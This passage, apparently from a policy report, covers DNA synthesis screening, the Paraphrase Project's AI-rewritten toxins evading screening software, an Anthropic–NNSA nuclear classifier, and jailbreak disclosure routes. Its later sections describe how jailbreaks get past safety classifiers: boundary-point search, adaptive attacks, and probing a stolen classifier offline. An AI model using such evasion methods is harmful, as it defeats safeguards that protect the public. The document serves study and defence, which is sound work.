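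SecureDNA's staff build the list from American, European and Chinese export controls and those of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The staff also add all known viruses that can make people ill, and those described in the scientific literature as potential causes of a pandemic. They receive automated alerts about new threats. They first add all of a new threat's 30-letter windows for immediate protection, and later replace these with a more carefully chosen set.

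Baum and colleagues would eventually like scientists to be able to report an unpublished threat to a single approved curator, who would add it to the hazard list without telling anyone else. This would keep the warning's audience about as small as possible, but nobody could correct the curator's mistakes, whereas NCMEC's repeated reviews correct mistakes about abuse images. A second curator would slightly increase the risk of a leak but would probably catch many errors.

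Some laboratories need DNA that the system would refuse. At present a supplier may have to contact the customer's biosafety officer, the person at an institution who approves work with dangerous organisms. SecureDNA replaces some of these calls with a digital permit called an exemption token:

1. The researcher chooses the hazards that the project requires and sends a request to the biosafety officer.
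2. The officer approves it with a digital signature. The authority to sign comes from a national biosafety body, which in turn gets it from the SecureDNA Foundation.
3. The researcher submits the token with the order and proves their identity with a small hardware key or a one-time code.
4. The system allows the listed hazards and notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

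A token covers only what the officer approved. A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine could get one for dangerous strains of bird flu, but it would need separate permission for sequences found only in the 1918 pandemic virus. Access is therefore tiered, and the person who grants it knows the laboratory. The laboratory loses some privacy, because the token it sends to the database server reveals which hazards it is allowed to order. The system also depends on careful biosafety officers, since one who approves every request would undo the screening for a whole institution.

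### American, British and European rules in 2026

In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes.

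Under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and send every order of 50 or more letters through a screening service that NIST has verified. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

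The earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will now test suppliers and maintain the official list of sequences of concern. A government list could settle many of the disagreements in NIST's own test. But NIST will have to decide how much of the list screeners and suppliers may see, and it has no guaranteed budget for the work.

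Verified screeners must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A service like SecureDNA can identify which hazard an order matched and which supplier sent it, but it doesn't have access to the rest of the order. Investigators would probably have to get that from the supplier.

The health department will publish a list of certified suppliers so that laboratories know where they may buy. This is in tension with one of the 2030 goals that Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want published information to leave enough doubt that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through, but the list also gives an attacker a clue about the companies missing from it. The attacker's doubt would matter less if every supplier had to screen.

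The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, welcomed it as a start but found some of its wording vague, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* article. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Gronvall would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural outbreaks too.

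Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded research. Manufacturers of synthetic DNA support a legal requirement, and so do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, who signed the open letter presented in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support it, because a company that pays for screening currently competes with others that don't.

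Britain has had screening guidance since October 2024, but it doesn't bind suppliers. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, partly to prevent the misuse of biotechnology. *Closing the implementation gap* sets out how the EU could use one framework for checking both sequences and customers. For now, national law is patchy. France, for example, has added synthetic DNA to its lists of controlled pathogens and toxins but hasn't told suppliers how to screen for it, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

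An international standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it. American purchasing rules may have more effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep access to the American market.

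## AI-redesigned toxin sequences and tiered access to the data

Screening software recognises a dangerous DNA order by its resemblance to a known hazard, so it can miss a harmful protein whose sequence AI has rewritten. In the autumn of 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found that freely available design tools could rewrite sequences in this way. They told a few companies and officials in confidence, and the public heard about the flaw only after software makers had worked on a fix. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the finished study in *Science*. Some of the study's data is AI output that might help an attacker, so researchers who want to see it must apply to IBBIS, the non-profit that maintains the Common Mechanism.

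### Testing the software on 72 proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Two chains with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes, much as two sentences can mean the same thing but share few words. Microsoft therefore called the work the Paraphrase Project.

Horvitz and Wittmann began with the toxin ricin, using AI tools to generate thousands of variants on a computer. They asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), whether their screening would catch the variants. Most got through, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

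Software adjusted to catch rewritten ricin might still miss other rewritten toxins, so the researchers and a growing team of partners expanded the test to 72 proteins. Team members said on a Microsoft Research podcast that 62 were toxins, chosen because of export controls or similar concerns, and 10 were viral proteins. The viral proteins provided a different kind of test because they often have several functions and tolerate few changes in shape. The team generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each protein, about 70,000 in all.

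The team then used a computer to predict how each variant would fold, and scored each one on confidence in the prediction and on how closely the predicted shape matched the original protein's. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work like the original, so they were the most important for the software to catch.

The four screening tools' results varied widely before the fix, and in some cases a tool flagged hardly any of the high-scoring variants. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in their December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, that the tools caught 97% of these variants on average after the fix.

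The average tool would still miss about 30 of every thousand high-scoring variants. An attacker wouldn't know which 30, and nearly all the orders they placed to find out would be flagged. With a record of which variants the software missed, they could avoid that trial and error, so the record is more dangerous than the variants alone.

### What the computer study leaves unknown

Nobody in the project made any of the redesigned proteins. A real protein might fold differently from the prediction, or fold as predicted and still not be toxic, so the study doesn't establish how many of the 70,000 variants, if any, would be dangerous. If hardly any of the high-scoring variants are toxic, the flaw was less serious than the first results suggested. But some low-scoring variants might be toxic, and the 97% figure doesn't cover those.

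A later laboratory study by Ikonomova and colleagues tested the question on harmless proteins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cite it as evidence that the design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and differs enough from the original to get past the updated software. This is reassuring about the tools tested, but toxins may not behave like the harmless proteins. The only direct way to find out would be to make rewritten toxins and test their toxicity, which would create the hazard that screening is meant to prevent.

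Wittmann and colleagues also examined whether the updated software would recognise a rewritten gene that someone had ordered in pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments of various lengths and added about 170,000 fragments from harmless proteins. They graded each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts both missed hazards and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

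TP and TN are the numbers of hazardous and harmless sequences that the tool classified correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool that guesses at random scores about 0. On a test set of 100 hazardous and 100 harmless sequences, a tool that catches 90 hazards and raises 10 false alarms scores 0.8, while one that catches 75 and raises 25 scores 0.5.

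The four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on fragments of 50 letters, the shortest orders that the new American policy covers. Two did well without further changes. Another missed too many hazards and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but other versions of both did better. The test somewhat favoured the software, because the researchers used only rewritten sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. It therefore gives little information about fragments of the variants that most tools missed.

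Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated software is effective against widely used design tools, but they expect it to become less effective as those tools improve. A scientist who commented through the Science Media Centre when the *Science* paper came out also considered predicting future harmful designs a significant challenge. Software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does, instead of looking for a resemblance to known ones, is not yet ready for use. James Diggans of Twist, a co-author, would like the test repeated every six months.

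### Who was told, and when

| Date | Who learned of the flaw |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Twist and IDT, then a few trusted contacts, including the White House science office |
| The following months | Makers of screening software and other partners, in confidence |
| About July 2024 | Members of the IGSC, the DNA suppliers' consortium |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint that left out sensitive details |
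| October 2025 | Readers of *Science*, who got more of the details |

Horvitz's project page, *The Paraphrase Project*, dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023. A biosecurity official at the White House science office read the findings and called them the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, who suggested the kind of emergency-response team that handles such flaws in software.

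Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, then asked how dangerous the information was and whom the team could safely tell. According to Microsoft's feature article *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be included. Beal described such a person as "already in the room", so secrecy would gain nothing. This rule is sensible for specialists who are likely to help, but it can't identify a skilled person with bad intentions.

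Software makers had a first fix within one or two weeks, and Wittmann recalled that it reached all the major screening platforms. A supplier that used one of these platforms may therefore have had some protection against rewritten ricin without knowing why. Extending the fix to other proteins took much longer. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports ten months of confidential work. Around July 2024 the team told IGSC members about the flaw, gave them details of the fix, and explained how to get the updated software. The consortium has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries. Diggans, who chairs it, recalled that members were grateful to learn of the problem and a solution at the same time.

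The public waited about 14 months for disclosure, roughly nine times as long as CERT/CC's default embargo. As with jailbreaks, an earlier public warning would have done little to help potential victims. The wait also gave the team time to check that the fix worked on more than one toxin.

But anyone could download the ingredients of the attack for free, so others could have discovered it too. If the chance of rediscovery within 360 days was 50%, the chance during the ten months was about 44%. Most IGSC members didn't know during those months that they needed to watch for rewritten proteins. With a two-stage disclosure, the team could have told all members in 2023 to install the ricin fix and explained the reason later. A vague instruction to more than 40 companies might have started rumours, though, and the team would have had to weigh that risk against the benefit of months of partial protection.

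### How *Science* agreed to withhold data

Deciding what to publish took far longer than the first fix. According to Wittmann, the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to include and how to release it.

The team asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts for advice and got conflicting answers. Some wanted everything published so that people could check the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author of the study, recalled hearing from people who thought nobody should ever share such information and from others who thought defences were impossible without it.

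The team left some sensitive details out of the manuscript it sent to *Science* and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of them. Horvitz and colleagues then proposed that the journal publish the paper while a permanent gatekeeper held the remaining data and software and shared them with people it had vetted. They worked out the arrangement with IBBIS, and *Science* accepted it. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to handle an information hazard.

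According to Alexanian, the published paper contains much more information than the preprint did. Withholding data makes a warning less convincing. In January 2025, Alexanian discussed the preprint with scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design. They found it more persuasive than earlier papers about AI and biosecurity, many of which contained little data.

### Applying to IBBIS

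For each piece of information, the team asked how much it would help someone who could already run the public design tools. If the answer was hardly at all, the team published it. Alexanian described three tiers for the rest:

| Restricted material | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Would not have to generate them |
| The sequences and a record of which ones the software flagged | Would also know which ones it missed |
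| The software used in the study | Could produce more variants with little preparation |

An applicant gives IBBIS their identity, their institution and the reason they want the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. An approved applicant signs a usage agreement that is tailored to the case and bars them from disclosing the material. Alexanian modelled the procedure on the customer checks that DNA suppliers already make, and said that most people with a good reason should get access. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply if they think it has made a mistake.

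Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storing the data and running the programme permanently. It is modelled on the One Hundred Year Study on AI's endowment at Stanford University. The agreement also provides for a trusted successor if IBBIS can't continue. These precautions guard against the kind of funding scare that the CVE catalogue had in 2025.

IBBIS may declassify material when the risk subsides, but Microsoft's description gives no date or test for deciding when that has happened. The risk also won't fall at the same rate for all the material. A record of what an old version of the software missed becomes less useful to an attacker as suppliers install newer versions, but any redesigned sequence that does encode a working toxin will remain dangerous.

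If each laboratory that holds the material has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak within ten years is about 22% with five laboratories and 92% with 50. IBBIS can therefore give more laboratories access to the redesigned sequences than to the software. It could also lower the risk by requiring users to delete their copies when a project ends.

### Can outsiders check the results?

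Scientists normally expect to be able to repeat a published experiment, but here anyone who doubts the result needs permission to obtain the original sequences and software. Microsoft replies that the scheme lets vetted researchers repeat and extend the work, which they couldn't do if the team had kept the material secret. This is a good answer for researchers at well-known universities, but a weaker one for independent researchers or anyone who needs the data quickly and has to wait for a committee.

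How much delay matters depends on the data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia blogger, imagines an extreme case in which a separate proposal for restricting biological data might have covered much of the early coronavirus research, including studies of how the virus's mutations affected antibodies. Thousands of laboratories needed those results quickly. Far fewer need a collection of rewritten toxins, and most of those that do are working on screening, so a few weeks' wait is easier to accept.

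A harder problem is that a private organisation, IBBIS, decides who may check the work. Alexanian, who helped to design the access procedure, also co-wrote the study, and IBBIS maintains its own screening software. A researcher who suspects that the study exaggerates the danger, or that the updated software performs worse than reported, must therefore request the data from an organisation with an interest in the answer, and objections to a refusal go to the same organisation. The expert committee and the written reasons offer some protection, but an outside person who could overturn a refusal would offer more. The best evidence of whether the committee treats applicants fairly would be the number of requests it grants and refuses and how long applicants wait.

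A government agency might have more legal authority than IBBIS, but scientists in other countries could be reluctant to depend on it, and its priorities might change after an election. If Microsoft had kept the data itself, critics would have had to apply to the company that led the study. IBBIS seems the least bad of these options, and with the endowment it doesn't have to please Microsoft every year to keep the programme running.

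Some users don't need the sequences. A company that wants to know how well its software performs could send the software to IBBIS and get back a detection rate. It would need examples only if the rate was poor and its engineers had to find out why. IBBIS could then release a small sample instead of the whole collection.

Wittmann and colleagues have extended the scheme beyond the original study by putting the supplementary data from their 2026 work on fragments under IBBIS's control, because it includes the fragments and a record of how each tool classified them. They refer to the four software makers only by number. This makes it harder for an attacker to identify the weakest tool, but a DNA supplier reading the paper can't tell which one to buy.

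### Suppliers without the update

A fix protects only the suppliers that install it. Microsoft wrote in October 2025 that companies had adopted the fix "globally". Its *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) acknowledged that most screening was still voluntary and that standards varied between suppliers. Both statements can be true, since companies on several continents may have updated their software while others nearby don't screen at all.

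Critics can therefore argue that the publication alerted attackers to a weakness that some suppliers still have. The team responds that it waited until the fix was widely used and withheld the material that would help attackers most. Waiting longer would have done little for suppliers that don't screen orders, because attackers don't need to disguise what they order from them. The publication adds the most risk at suppliers that screen with old software, and the team could reduce that risk by contacting them directly.

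Regulators could find them by testing. Since August 2025 NIST has run a monthly test in which suppliers label 1,000 sequences, 400 of which have known answers, and receive a score. NIST gets the results without the suppliers' names, so it can follow the industry's overall performance but can't tell which company needs help. It also calls the test "baseline" screening, so a good score may reveal little about how a supplier's software handles AI-redesigned sequences. S. 3741, one of the bills that would make screening compulsory, also provides for compliance checks and has Microsoft's support.

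The people who handled this flaw have since begun building a permanent procedure. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe the work of the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which grew out of the IGSC and maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences. They point out that a flaw in one screening tool often affects others, partly because the tools depend on the same public data. Many jailbreaks also work on more than one AI model.

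The consortium has already coordinated the response to a second possible weakness, which a team led by Ben-Gurion University studied. It has also drawn up data-sharing agreements based on standard practice in computer security, and it is setting up a standing group to connect people who test the software with those who maintain it. With these in place, the next person to find a weakness shouldn't have to spend months deciding whom to tell.

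## A nuclear weapons classifier built from classified knowledge

IBBIS can show its toxin data to researchers it has vetted, but a government can rarely show its nuclear secrets to an AI company. In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, announced a classifier that recognises conversations about developing nuclear weapons. The NNSA had used its classified knowledge to help Anthropic build the classifier, without giving the company that knowledge.

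### What the government supplied

An AI company can't easily test how much its model can reveal about nuclear weapons, because its staff don't know which details are secret and so may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. American law can also restrict nuclear weapons information that someone worked out from public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute.

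Anthropic therefore asked the government to do the testing. NNSA staff began trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed no one had done with a frontier model before. After a year of this, the two sides built the classifier in four steps:

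1. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
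4. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. Anthropic made changes and repeated the cycle.

The NNSA couldn't release classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The synthetic prompts contained neither, so both organizations could read them. Anthropic described working around these restrictions as harder than the technical work.

SecureDNA's curators also know the hazards, while DNA suppliers learn only whether an order matches one. Anthropic learned more than those suppliers do, because it read the indicators. The NNSA had to decide how precisely it could describe the indicators without revealing the secrets behind them. A vaguer list is safer to share but probably produces a less accurate classifier.

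### A test with about 300 prompts

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the test used more than 300 prompts.

Judging by these figures, only about 80 of the 300 test prompts were benign. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong are the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful ones it missed. Harmful prompts therefore made up about 73% of the test (3.8 / 5.2), or about 220 prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11.

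A perfect score on 80 benign prompts is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign prompts would have about a 5% chance of getting through 80 without a mistake. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic trained the classifier on synthetic prompts too, so the test may have been easier than real use.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, where it did raise false alarms. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed this news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together for more context.

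The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. This shows that it worked outside the prepared test, but the testers used deliberately concerning prompts, whereas a spy would try to sound like a student. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well in real traffic but did not publish the number of true or false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

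The number of alarms matters because almost nobody who talks to a chatbot is trying to build a nuclear weapon. As an invented example, suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are dangerous and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 105 false alarms for each dangerous conversation it catches.

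In general, if *r* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

*dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

which comes to a little under 1% in this example. Perfect detection would hardly help, since it would only reduce the 105 false alarms per real case to 100. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million conversations | False alarms per real case caught |
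|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 |

The first row uses the lowest false-alarm rate that the 80 benign prompts could rule out. The true rate across all of Claude's traffic is surely much lower, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. Anthropic could estimate the rate more easily from real traffic. Nearly every conversation is harmless, so the share that the classifier flags is at most slightly higher than its false-alarm rate.

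A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second review keeps 95% of the real cases and throws out 99% of the false alarms, 90 real cases and 100 false ones remain, few enough for a small team to read. An intermediary that collected alarms from several companies would need the companies to do this filtering first. Otherwise it would mostly receive private conversations of students, journalists and engineers, and would have trouble finding the few real cases.

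### Did other companies adopt it?

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an agreement that could cover sharing such tools. It hoped that they would build similar safeguards with the NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could do so easily. It is less clear whether they would receive a finished classifier, the NNSA's indicators or a description of the method. The NNSA would presumably have a say over sharing the indicators.

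No other company appears to have announced that it uses the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published in January, lists classifiers among possible safeguards for nuclear security but does not report that any company has adopted this one. Companies may be using it quietly, since the Forum is cautious about what it publishes on nuclear security. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, it releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because of information and attention hazards.

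The January update also gives a reason to doubt how much such a classifier can achieve. Nuclear experts at the Forum's 2025 workshops thought an attacker's main obstacle was getting high-quality nuclear material, and that lack of knowledge was a smaller one. They worried most about theft of material and sabotage of nuclear plants. A model could help with either by piecing together public information about a site, and a classifier that looks for questions about weapons development might not flag this. However, the workshops deliberately concentrated on the security of plants and materials because progress on weapons development would have required highly classified information. The NNSA has that information, so its work covers a risk that the Forum left aside.

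In 2026 the partnership ran into a dispute over other uses of Claude. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported on 6 March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of the company's technology. Anthropic sued three days later, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the department among the defendants.

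Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA but would struggle to keep it accurate. If a new version began to miss a warning sign whose importance only the government understands, Anthropic's staff might not notice. An independent body with security-cleared staff might have kept this work separate from a dispute over military contracts, though the NNSA would still have decided what to tell it.

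### Why hashes fail for prompts

Matching prompts by hash, as platforms do with abuse images, would be simpler than training a classifier, but it would miss reworded prompts. Hashing works for images because a resized photograph still looks much the same, whereas a person can change every word of a question and keep its meaning. "How do I fix a leaking tap?" and "Water keeps dripping from the faucet, any remedy?" have no word in common, so their hashes would not match. A hash designed to tolerate small edits would also miss this pair, and it might wrongly match the first question with "How do I cause a leaking tap?", which differs by one word and has the opposite meaning.

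An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if the wording or the language differs. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how the comparison works:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| How do I fix a leaking tap? | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 1 |
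| Water keeps dripping from the faucet, any remedy? | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.96 |
| A recipe for lemon cake | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.36 |

To get the similarity, a program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. For the first two texts, that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. This simple form works because the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1. An intermediary could send companies the embeddings of known hazardous prompts, and each company could flag any prompt whose similarity to one of them exceeds a threshold.

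Such a list would still raise false alarms, since a historian and a weapon designer may ask about the same subject. More seriously, embeddings can reveal the text they were made from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. The model repeatedly corrected its guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the target. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly two dozen words) verbatim. It could also recover patients' full names from the embeddings of clinical notes.

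That attack required training a new model for each type of embedding. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, removed this requirement. Its method recovers the main content of a text, though often not its exact wording. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, also from 2025, Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated embeddings from one model's format into another's without matching pairs to learn from. This let them infer sensitive facts about the underlying documents without access to the model that produced the embeddings, so keeping that model secret is poor protection.

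An attacker may only need to recover the main content of a hazardous prompt from its embedding, so an intermediary should protect a list of embeddings about as carefully as the prompts themselves. Adding random noise to the embeddings makes the prompts harder to reconstruct, but too much noise also makes the matching unreliable.

### Training a defence from a few examples

A classifier can recognise wordings it has never seen if it is trained on enough varied examples, but a researcher who reports a new jailbreak may have only one or two. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied whether that is enough. They gave a language model one example of each of several kinds of jailbreak, had it write many more in the same style, and trained a classifier on the results.

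The classifier cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of new variants by a factor of more than 15. If half of all attempts had succeeded before, about one in 480 would now succeed with the same kinds of jailbreak and about one in 30 with new variants. An attacker using new variants would then have an even chance of succeeding within 21 attempts. The method therefore gives a company a fast first defence, but someone who varies the jailbreak can still get through fairly soon.

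Later work needs no examples of jailbreaks. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote rules for which kinds of content were forbidden and which were allowed, and had a language model generate training examples from those rules. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4% against a protected one. The NNSA project used much the same method, with the government's indicators as the rules.

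In January 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a version that needs less compute in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A small classifier screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. With the invented share of dangerous conversations used above and 95% detection, it would still raise more than 50 false alarms for each dangerous conversation it caught.

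Testing a defence on a fixed set of jailbreaks can make it look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. A company that trains a classifier on a reported jailbreak should therefore have people try to get past the new version before considering the problem solved.

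These results would let an intermediary share less. It could receive one example of a jailbreak, generate the variants itself and send companies only a trained classifier, so the original prompt would stay with the finder and the intermediary. But a company that can't see the examples can't easily find out why the classifier flags a harmless conversation, and it would have to ask the intermediary to fix every such mistake.

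### What a classifier gives away

Anyone who can send text to a classifier and see whether it gets flagged can learn something about the boundary between what the classifier flags and what it allows. They can change a flagged prompt a little at a time until it passes. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search. Using only a yes-or-no result for each attempt, they found universal jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

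Their search triggered many flags. A company that watches for accounts with repeated flags could interrupt such an attack, much as SecureDNA watches for unusual patterns of queries, which is a good reason not to judge each conversation on its own. According to its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic already uses more powerful classifiers after the fact to look for jailbreak attempts. The report leaves out some details because they could help attackers.

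An attacker is much better off if the classifier itself leaks. With a copy on their own computer, they can try millions of prompts without alerting any company. If several companies hold identical copies, any prompt that gets past the stolen one will probably get past the others.

A stolen classifier could also help an attacker judge answers. If its designers had trained it to score how close a weapon design is to one that works, an attacker without the expertise to judge designs could ask an unprotected model for thousands of them and keep those with the highest scores. A classifier that only recognises the subject and apparent purpose of a conversation would be much less useful for this. The NNSA's indicators seem to cover only subject and purpose, and because the agency limited what went into them, even a complete reconstruction of the list shouldn't reveal more than the agency agreed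 to share with Anthropic.

As with a list of image hashes, the intermediary could keep the classifier on its own servers, but companies would then have to send it their users' conversations. Or each company could train its own classifier from the same indicators. A prompt that got past one might still fail against the others, and a leak would expose only one company's version. The classifiers would vary in quality, though, so the intermediary would have to test each one, preferably with outside testers who try to break it. Government testers in the United States and Britain have done this for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that they found weaknesses in its early classifiers before and after deployment, and that Anthropic used the findings to strengthen them.

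## Jailbreak reports from outside researchers

Government testers work with Anthropic by arrangement, but many people who find jailbreaks have no such relationship with the companies whose models they test. Suppose an independent researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. No single report reaches all four companies by default. The researcher can ask CERT/CC to coordinate, as the finders of Inception did, or choose among five other routes:

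| Route | Open to | Payment | How long the finder must keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for CBRN jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Yes | Indefinitely, unless the company consents |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Until the date agreed with Anthropic |
| A complaint inside the product, as at Google | Any user | No | No agreed period |
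| Sale to 0DIN, Mozilla's buyer of AI flaws | Adults who prove their identity and aren't under US sanctions | Yes | Until 0DIN publishes |
| Publication | Anyone | No | Not at all |

The entries for the AI companies describe their terms in August 2026, and the entry for 0DIN describes those of October.

### Bounties under an NDA

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. Software companies have offered bounties for years, and in August 2024 Anthropic extended its own to universal jailbreaks. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), invited participants would attack an unreleased safety system, and only repeatable jailbreaks that drew out a variety of bad answers would count. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a 2025 programme that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics.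 Few people can earn that much. Four teams shared $55,000 in an Anthropic jailbreak challenge, and only one of them passed every level with a clearly universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paid for CBRN jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no other leading developer with a concrete route for reporting them. Both companies make participants sign an NDA. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under Anthropic's terms, participants need its consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

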